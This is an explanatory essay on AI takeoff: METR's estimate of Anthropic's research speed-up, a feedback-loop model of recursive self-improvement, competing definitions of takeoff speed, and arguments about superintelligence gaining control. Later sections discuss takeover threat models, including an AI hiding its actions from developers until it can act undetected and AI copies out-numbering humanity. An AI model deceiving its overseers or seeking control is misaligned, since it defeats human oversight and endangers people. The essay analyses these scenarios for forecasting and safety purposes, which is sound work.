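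Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

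His reason is plausible, since a technique that doubles one company's pace would be valuable to every other company. But it also means outsiders would have the least evidence when a company had found something important.

In August, Anthropic publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research, although a company preparing to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its risk report from that month. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible that the company had passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.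 It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. None of this is a strong reason to doubt the 1.9 figure. There is more reason for caution because METR studied only one company, whose data nobody else has examined.

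### Evidence from outside Anthropic

A company can speed up without the whole field doing so, for example if it started behind and is catching up. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the field by fitting eight curves to each of several records of AI performance. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant rate of progress. Epoch repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways. One of them draws a gradual line between successive record-setting models, because more frequent releases could otherwise look like faster progress.

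Epoch AI's own index shows an acceleration, but it began before the period METR studied. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to 1 September 2026, it estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Released models from all companies therefore gave little sign of a second acceleration in 2026.

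Anthropic's doubling would come on top of that earlier one, since METR's comparison period starts in March 2024. Epoch AI's steady trend doesn't refute Anthropic's doubling, because three of Anthropic's newest models were still unreleased. But if Anthropic's pace has doubled and it releases its best models, the public index should start to rise faster. That would be a useful check, because outsiders could test the models themselves.

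Epoch AI's index is also made up of tests, so it can't show whether AI is getting better at research that is hard to grade. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

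Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and both companies have since produced stronger models. But the study shows why AI's share of the work is a poor guide to progress. AI did all the engineering without producing a result that the original researchers would accept.

The gap also appears in ordinary programming. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. At that rate, a laboratory that counted every passing change as finished work would overestimate its AI's usable output by about a factor of two.

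The technologist Ramez Naam thinks this gap undermines the usual forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. It tracks the length of real research task, measured by how long a person would need, that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's time horizon implied, and the shortfall was growing.

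This is some of the best evidence against treating benchmark gains as research gains, because it comes from work that a company needed done. It doesn't contradict METR's doubling, though, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Progress can also accelerate and still fall short of a steep forecast. If task length had been growing by 50% a year and began growing by 100%, growth would still be far below a forecast of 700%.

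Anthropic has some evidence that its models are also improving at less clearly defined work. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But these are still coding tasks, and it is easier for someone to judge a finished program than to find out whether a research direction was worth a year's work.

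### Does the loop sustain itself?

The pace of AI progress can double without the acceleration sustaining itself. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham present *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026) as a way to work out whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Better algorithms may produce a much more capable AI, but the feedback stays weak if that AI finds few further improvements.

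The simplest version of this calculation needs only one number. Suppose that growth in chips and staff improves AI by 1 unit, and that the better AI then speeds up research enough to add another g units. Those g units add g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

With g at 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, but each round of improvement adds only half as much as the one before. If the company stopped adding chips and staff, the extra improvements would shrink toward zero. Progress can continue without those additions only if g is at least 1, because each round then adds at least as much as the last.

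| Loop strength (g) | Pace relative to no feedback | Increase in g needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 times |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 1.25 times |

In the September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In this formula, that means g is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%. METR's central figures imply a larger speedup. If AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, g is about 0.4 and the loop would have to become two and a half times as strong.

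METR's estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with both views. If we still assume that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, an overall pace of 1.3 implies that the loop must become more than five times as strong to sustain itself, which is within Naam's range. A pace of 3 implies that it must become slightly less than twice as strong. The METR report came out after both Naam's September essay and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It makes a very weak loop less likely, but it doesn't show that the loop is close to sustaining itself.

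The formula probably understates g in one respect, because it assumes that all the rounds of feedback have had time to work, and the models that Anthropic finished training in October can hardly have affected its research yet. But if progress on gradable tasks overstates progress in research, as Naam's data suggest, g is lower than METR's figures imply. AI that gets much better at tests but only slightly better at research does little to improve its successor.

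The value of g can also change. It should rise as AI takes over more of the research, and fall if ideas get harder to find or chips for experiments run short. An increase from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the pace from 1.67 to 2.5 times what it would be without feedback. Outsiders would see progress accelerate again, but the loop would still depend on a growing supply of chips, so further acceleration next year would not be enough to show that the loop sustains itself.

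METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, and for any g below 1, the pace of progress depends on that growth. If the outside inputs grew half as fast, then under the formula, the pace would eventually halve, however useful the AI was.

METR also looked for obstacles to the acceleration and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. thezvi gives this finding a lot of weight, and says that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR was not confident in its final assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if nothing blocks progress for a year, the self-improvement loop could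 still need more chips every year.

The surest way to measure g would be to hold a laboratory's computing power fixed and see whether its AI could keep progress accelerating, but no leading company is likely to try this while its competitors are buying chips. Otherwise, measuring g would require knowing how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved and how much research effort each improvement took. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are among the figures Anthropic redacted.

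## How the length and shape of takeoff are described

People usually call takeoff slow or fast, but they use these words for three different properties. Duration is how long takeoff lasts. Continuity is whether AI improves along a steady path or in sudden jumps. Locality is whether one project makes most of the gains or many projects share them.

These properties can come in any combination. AI could improve smoothly, doubling in ability every day, and complete a takeoff in three weeks. It could also make one huge jump, then stall for twenty years before reaching superintelligence. One company could pull ahead of its rivals over five years, or a published discovery could let fifty laboratories leap forward in the same month.

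Duration does affect locality, though. If a company's rivals are six months behind, a two-week takeoff would end before theirs began. In a ten-year takeoff, the same lead would be only a twentieth of the total time.

Even careful writers have to guess which property of takeoff someone means. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, usually speaks only of a slow takeoff, and assumes that he means a continuous one too. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two other ideas that people often merge: that AGI will appear suddenly, and that progress will explode once it exists. The second could be true even if AGI arrives gradually.

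### Bostrom's durations

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He measured this from human-level AI to an intellect vastly greater than all of humanity's combined, a later endpoint than superintelligence as he defined it in 1998. According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for a reading group on the book, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

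The moderate category is wide enough to include both a two-month takeoff and a nine-year one. A three-week takeoff falls between fast and moderate. In Burtsev's model, the interval from AGI to superintelligence ranged from about five months to 72 years, so even the strongest feedback produced a moderate takeoff. The research group AI Impacts considers Bostrom's categories consistent with common usage but notes that writers seldom make clear what counts as takeoff having happened.

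The older terms "soft" and "hard" divide takeoffs differently. A five-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but soft by the LessWrong Wiki's. The wiki suggests that a takeoff might be soft because the AI's learning algorithm demands too much of the hardware or because the AI has to wait for feedback from its surroundings. The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a fast takeoff as lasting perhaps days or hours, and suggests that a slow one might show up as economic growth of 10 to 30% a year.

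### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth instead of clock time. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

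An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves several years of growth at more than six times the present rate.

The table applies the test to two invented economies.

| Year | Growth in A | Output of A | Growth in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | | 100 |
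| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 25% | 199 | 6% | 123 |
| 6 | 40% | 279 | 10% | 135 |
| 7 | 100% | 558 | 100% | 270 |

Economy A's output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, before its one-year doubling in year 7, so its takeoff is slow. Economy B's output grows by at most 27% over any four years before year 7, so its takeoff is fast. B's output more than doubles over the four years ending in year 7, but that period doesn't count because it includes the one-year doubling.

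The test measures how much warning people get from economic growth, and small differences can change the result. If A had grown by 15% instead of 40% in year 6, its output would not quite have doubled in its best four years, and its takeoff would count as fast. People living in A would still have seen output more than double in six years.

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled in some period without first doubling in a period four times as long. It points to the years between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, as a case, though estimates of world output that long ago are mostly guesswork.

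### How a slow takeoff can come sooner

Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI will change the world sooner, because weaker AI speeds up research on the way to human level. Suppose human-level AI is ten years of research away at today's pace. If AI doesn't help with research until it reaches human level, and progress then accelerates sharply, superintelligence might follow a month later, just after year 10.

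Suppose instead that AI speeds up research gradually. Research runs at today's pace for three years, at twice that pace for two, and at four times that pace from then on. Human-level AI arrives after five years and nine months. Even if superintelligence takes another year, it arrives more than three years earlier than in the sudden case, although the takeoff is twelve times as long.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same argument but explicitly states its main assumption, that AI is equally hard to build in both cases. Yudkowsky did not accept that assumption in a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He called Christiano's wording "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further from today. If human-level AI needed thirty years of research at today's pace, the gradual path in the example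 would reach superintelligence after almost twelve years, later than in the sudden case. So people who predict a slow takeoff are predicting an earlier one only if they don't also think AI is much harder to build.

Many people in the debate came to think "slow" was the wrong word because it sounds like a prediction that superintelligence is far away, and some feared policymakers would read it that way. Critics proposed "soft" and "hard" or "smooth" and "sharp" instead. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would be more exact, but one critic thought they had too many syllables to catch on.

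The words "soft" and "smooth" are also misleading, because they suggest that people would have time to adjust. One commenter compared Christiano's slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running a hundred times as fast, with 150 years of change in 18 months. Others would rather replace paired terms such as "slow" and "fast" with a starting point, an endpoint and the number of years between them. This takes longer to say but leaves much less room for misunderstanding.

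### Barnett's list and the objection to GDP

In 2020 Matthew Barnett compiled the definitions of takeoff he knew of, because when he asked people who argued about "slow" and "fast" takeoff for details, they often meant something he hadn't expected. His list included definitions by Tobias Baumann, who looked at AI's share of the economy, and Eric Drexler, who expected AI to develop as many specialised services before any single system could do everything.

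| Source of the definition | What a slow, soft or continuous takeoff looks like | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superintelligence comes decades or centuries after human-level AI | Duration |
| Christiano | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Continuity of economic growth |
| Barnett | AI improves about as past trends would lead people to expect | Continuity |
| Baumann | AI's share of economic activity rises slowly | Duration |
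| Hanson | No project gets far ahead of the rest of the world | Locality |
| Drexler | Many specialised services improve one another | Locality |

One objection to Barnett's preferred term, "continuous takeoff", is that a curve can be continuous and still rise almost vertically. Past trends are also a poor guide when the growth rate changes. Extrapolating from the 1700s, for example, would have missed most of the growth of the 1800s.

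He also listed "no takeoff", the view that economic growth will never become extremely fast (above roughly 30% a year) after AI arrives. Because this definition concerns only the economy, the world could get superintelligence without a takeoff.

Kokotajlo objected to economic definitions altogether in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, could come well before or well after growth accelerates, but probably before. A government that waited for growth to accelerate might therefore act too late.

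In the discussion under his post, one participant argued that by 1700, when world growth first began to look unusual, the point of no return had already passed. Scaled to modern growth rates, the situation resembles an American economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in 7. A cautious observer might not accept that something had changed until the end of those 22 years.

Output figures can also understate how powerful a technology has become. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same basket of goods costs 55% of its old price. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50%. The basket's price therefore makes the second AI look only slightly better than the first.

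Christiano chose economic growth because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. When critics rejected economic measures, he offered to predict any other measure they named. The offer is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection, because a measure can be easy to predict and still change too late to be useful as a warning. Christiano's test is probably better for settling bets afterwards than for deciding when to act.

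### One project or many

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI was improving its own methods of thinking, the improvements would either peter out quickly or explode. He thought a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

That middle ground looks wider under the growth equation than he suggested, because a takeoff can last several years even if the returns aren't exactly balanced. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes 35 months with an exponent of 1.2 and 121 months with an exponent of 0.8.

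Yudkowsky also drew evidence from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. He thought this "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which a mind becomes far more powerful. The first project to cross that threshold could get far ahead of the others, even if their systems had looked almost as good the day before.

Unused hardware could make the jump larger. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that researchers with a working artificial brain could make it 100 times as large by using 100 times as many chips, and might run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, adding that a new human-level AI could learn a great deal by reading the internet.

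A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that an AI reaching human level would still have unread internet text and extra hardware to draw on. If it could read very fast, it would presumably have read most of the internet already, and developers would already have bought the extra hardware if it was cheap and useful. Another commenter replied that a weaker AI might be unable to use those resources. But then the jump comes from whatever suddenly made the AI able to use them, which also needs explaining.

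Hanson expected many people and companies to share the gains, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, when one group's invention became the starting point for another's. He still expected fast change, and argued in his work on machine intelligence that the world economy might come to double every few months. He expected the first human-like AIs to be simulated human brains, and thought they would transform the whole economy rather than make one project dominant.

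He also asked why other tools that help people make better tools had not improved explosively. His example was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's plan to build computer tools that would help their makers improve them rapidly. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates why such feedback is usually weak. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of that working time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement.

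An AI company gets much more help from its own product, particularly if AI writes most of its code. This makes Hanson's comparison with ordinary tools weaker than it was in 2008. But the company still relies on others for chips, power and published research, so a strong feedback loop doesn't guarantee that it will advance far beyond everyone else.

Locality may also depend on what drives the explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* suggests that an explosion driven by software would probably start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion depended on better chip technology, companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also hold power. If it required a large expansion of industry, China and the Gulf states might play a bigger part. Hanson's picture best fits the industrial case,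 and Yudkowsky's fits the software case.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual takeoff, with a different argument from Hanson's. He argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something, so if many people are trying to build it, somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect on the world, so AI would already have changed the world a great deal by the time very powerful AI arrived. He thought the history of technology mostly supported him, and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

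Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions of a powerful AI would exist first, but he did not think they would matter. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor produced hardly any power an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, though it was almost able to sustain one by then. Similarly, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had a tenth of its transactions. An AI might do nothing suspicious while it could hide only 95% of its actions from its developers, then act as soon as it could hide all of them.

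He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from showing up in economic figures. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. In his main scenario, the world economy grows by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. The exchange therefore included two separate disagreements, because AI could improve gradually in the laboratory and still have sudden effects outside it.

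Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the chimpanzee example at length. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that evolution had neglected. He argued that AI companies want useful products and would not neglect such an easy improvement. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs excellent products but has no sales department. Opening one would greatly increase its sales, but few companies neglect sales in the first place.

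Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows what kinds of mind are possible, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could eventually do nuclear physics, whatever evolution was selecting for. This is good evidence that such designs exist, but not that AI developers will find one before their weaker systems have had large effects. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge. If so, the difference between an individual human's brain and a chimpanzee's explains less of that success than Yudkowsky supposed.

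Christiano argued that an AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied by returning to the reactor analogy. A chain reaction dies out if each round produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, but at 1.001 times it grows until something stops it.

If each round of a nuclear chain reaction multiplies the number of neutrons by 0.999, fewer than one in 20,000 remains after 10,000 rounds, whereas a factor of 1.001 increases the number about 22,000-fold. But at 1.001, the number takes 693 rounds to double. In a reactor, a round lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI improvement took a month, one doubling would take about 58 years. Crossing the threshold of 1 therefore produces a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short or AI goes well past the threshold in one step. Christiano could accept that the threshold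 exists and still expect a gradual takeoff.

In a live discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano described an AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive, then doubles the field's speed again after six months and again after another three. Yudkowsky asked whether this would count as doubling if journal editors were as slow as ever. Christiano said he meant overall output, including all real delays. He also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds.

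Yudkowsky and Christiano had great difficulty finding a prediction that would distinguish their views, because Yudkowsky also expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before the end. Three months later they bet on when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Yudkowsky was only slightly more optimistic about AI's chances than Christiano, and neither result would have been strong evidence about takeoff. Christiano was also uncertain of his own view. According to Alexander, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

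### The record of past jumps

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reported that, across 37 trends, ten events had clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and another five had produced between ten and a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts jumps of at least ten years in 20 of 38 trends when less certain cases are included.

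These figures don't measure how likely an average technology is to jump, because the team looked for trends that might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Even that figure overstates the chance of a jump near human-level AI, because it covers each technology's whole history. A technology with one jump in a century has about a 1% chance of jumping in any given year.

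Some of the jumps also mattered less than their size suggests. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells about six times as high as anything launched before, but it did little for Germany's war effort. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was more useful. It cut the crossing time sharply because any aeroplane able to cover the distance was much faster than a ship.

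Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. AI software has recently become about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a 59,000-fold gain over ten years. A sudden hundredfold improvement would equal only about four years of progress, too little to count as a jump, but it could still matter enormously to a company that already had human-level AI researchers.

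The causes of past jumps may be more informative than their number. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two main causes. One is that few people are working on a problem, as with powered flight before the Wright brothers, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The other is that a technology can't work until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons. Too many companies are now working on AI for the first cause to apply, so a sudden takeoff would require the second, with some final piece that makes the rest far more powerful.

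AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AI is especially likely to progress in a sudden jump and found none of them convincing, though it treats the question as open. One argument is that a company could copy its first AGI thousands of times. AI Impacts replies that this is true of most software, and that each copy would usually replace a slightly worse program, so copying can make an existing jump bigger but doesn't cause one.

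### What the build-up of language models can show

Language models provide some evidence that wasn't available in the 2008 and 2021 debates. When OpenAI released its coding model Codex in 2021, Yudkowsky thought it had arrived suddenly and was surprisingly capable. Christiano considered it nearly useless and expected a series of slightly better coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Progress since then has looked much more like Christiano's prediction. METR concluded that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace while AI was still mainly assisting people, so weaker AI has had a substantial effect, at least on AI research.

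The build-up also weakens the argument from unused resources. Companies already spend heavily on chips, and they trained their models on much of the best available text long before those models reached human level, as the reading-group commenter had expected. Moving chips from other work could still give a company about twenty times as many AI researchers, well below the hundredfold increase in chips that Yudkowsky imagined.

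The evidence on locality is mixed. Several companies have built strong general models, and none has yet outgrown the rest of the world, which is what Hanson expected. But a single model can now write code, prove theorems and answer legal questions, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's picture of specialised systems and simulated brains. Outsiders also see only the models that companies release, so they could miss a growing gap between the leader and everyone else.

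It is harder to decide whether the models' own progress was gradual. In a discussion that Alexander summarised, Barnett pointed out that successive GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a test of predicting text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted the models' new abilities from that trend. On one version of the measure, where lower is better, a model scoring 0.95 was a toy and one scoring 0.90 was still largely useless, but one scoring 0.80 was useful. Both were right, because a test score can improve smoothly while what people can do with a model changes suddenly.

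Years of steady scores can't show at what score AI will be able to run its own research. The figures from METR's investigation at Anthropic imply a loop strength of about 0.4. At a strength of 1, the loop would sustain itself without more chips or staff. If new models raised the strength by 0.1 at a time, AI would progress 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 times as fast as it would without feedback before the loop reached 1. People would then have several chances to notice, but they would get no such warning if a single new model raised the strength from 0.4 to 1.2. Christiano's view implies small steps, while Yudkowsky's allows a large one. Nobody has measured loop strength well enough to tell how big the steps have been so far.

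## Why the endpoint is control over civilisation's future

The Alignment Forum defines takeoff as ending when an AI is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. Superintelligence is a level of mental ability, while control also depends on what the AI can reach, who else has similar systems and whether anyone can stop it. The definition includes both because many people who worry about takeoff think that superintelligence would bring control, or come very close to it. Someone can reject this causal claim and still accept everything else about takeoff.

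### What counts as superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing person or organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and can solve problems that people can't in practice, much as people can do things that no other animal can.

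An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. While someone spent ten seconds asking it a question, it could do almost 28 hours of thinking.

Adding members to a collective usually helps less than adding speed. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. Organisations are also slow to react. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief immediately, but the company's collective intelligence helps, if at all, through procedures that managers worked out months or years before.

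Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things. But the timing of a takeoff depends on which form counts, because a collective of a million human-level AIs might exist years before any single system that was far better than a human expert. Bostrom's 2014 account could count that collective as superintelligent, unlike his 1998 definition.

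Google DeepMind's report compares AI with organisations from the start. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly as intelligent as the median person, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

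They also considered a stricter test, under which an AI is superintelligent if help from a large group of people makes virtually no difference to what it can do. They rejected this test partly because people would still have to decide which results were useful to them.

### Able to control, or in control?

Neither account includes control in its definition of superintelligence. A system that designs medicines could meet DeepMind's standard even if the people it worked for switched it off every evening. Genewein and colleagues also warn against treating superintelligence as unlimited power. Even an AI far beyond human level might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

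The definition of takeoff also includes the ability to control civilisation, which an AI might have and never use. Takeoff could end with an AI that could overrule every government but only answers questions. People would still run the world, but only as long as the AI didn't stop them.

The word "capable" is also ambiguous, because it can mean having only the skill to do something or having the means as well. A chess master without a board has the skill to play but not the means. If skill is enough, takeoff ends when an AI has the necessary skills, even if its developers keep it sealed off. If the AI also needs access to networks, money or machines, its developers can postpone the end of takeoff by withholding them.

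*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the conditions that could let an AI acting on its own cause a permanent catastrophe. The AI would need capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and the safeguards against it would have to be weak. Capability and strategic competence describe the AI's skills, but the other conditions depend largely on how people run it, so on this account skills alone don't determine whether an AI could take control.

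### The argument from capability to control

People who think that superintelligence would bring control usually argue something like this:

1. AI becomes better than people at research and strategy.
2. Because software is easy to copy and speed up, a great many such AIs soon exist, all thinking quickly.
3. Together they develop technology, or gather resources, that nobody else has.
4. This gives them, or whoever directs them, a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination.
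5. The holder uses the advantage to take control and then keeps it.

The takeoff definition requires only the first four steps, since it depends on whether an AI could take control. The fifth step matters for what happens afterwards.

Bostrom imagined an AI with several "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) says these include doing AI research, breaking into computers, manipulating people, making money, planning and inventing weapons. These skills are different enough that AI might acquire them years apart. An AI can practise programming millions of times because a computer can check the result, but nobody can rerun an election or a war to see which plan works best, and human opponents change their behaviour once they see what an AI is doing.

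So superhuman research may come well before superhuman strategy. The argument still holds, because a big enough technological lead can make up for mediocre planning, but it then depends more on technology.

Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, without being any smarter than people. Using a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and costs far more to train than to run. Its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more chips.

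These figures depend a lot on how much computing each copy needs. If each copy needed a thousand times as much because it had to think at length about every task, the developer could run several hundred thousand copies, roughly the staff of one or two large technology companies. That would be a formidable workforce, but nobody expects a company of that size to overpower the rest of the world. The number could still grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, someone who can run one AI today could then run more AIs than there are people.

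A large population of researchers may also achieve less than its size suggests. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, because scientists can read only a small part of what others write. Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One asked whether anyone believed that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace. That objection is a good reason to think the estimate is too extreme, but a hundred million AI scientists would still need some way to find and use one another's best ideas.

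**Technology and resources.** The discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) considered a project with a billion-dollar budget, which would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outproduce the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would leave it with a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A company already spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold rise to match the first project after its 10,000-fold rise.

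One commenter replied that a project wouldn't need to outproduce everybody, because a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough to give it control. Christiano was sceptical, because he thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also needs equipment and trained people. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to start taking other people's. He said a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with today's unprepared world, but he doubted that the world would still be unprepared once human-level AI looked close.

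The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are the usual example of a small group beating a far larger one. Cortés and Pizarro each brought only a few hundred men, but disease killed many of their opponents, and many local rebels fought on their side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, and might gain power by advising one side in a war between people. That makes the comparison more realistic, but it also means the Spaniards didn't win through technology alone.

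EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. The article also suggests that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder might have to withstand any attack, including future ones. An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without having this kind of advantage, for instance by destroying both civilisation and itself.

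The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, and one commenter on *Superintelligence 7* thought it could have used them to dominate the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might also have withstood the loss of a few cities. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found domination much harder.

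Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making, which could be an AI or a world government. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) argues that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. A singleton might also interfere very little, perhaps only to prevent catastrophes.

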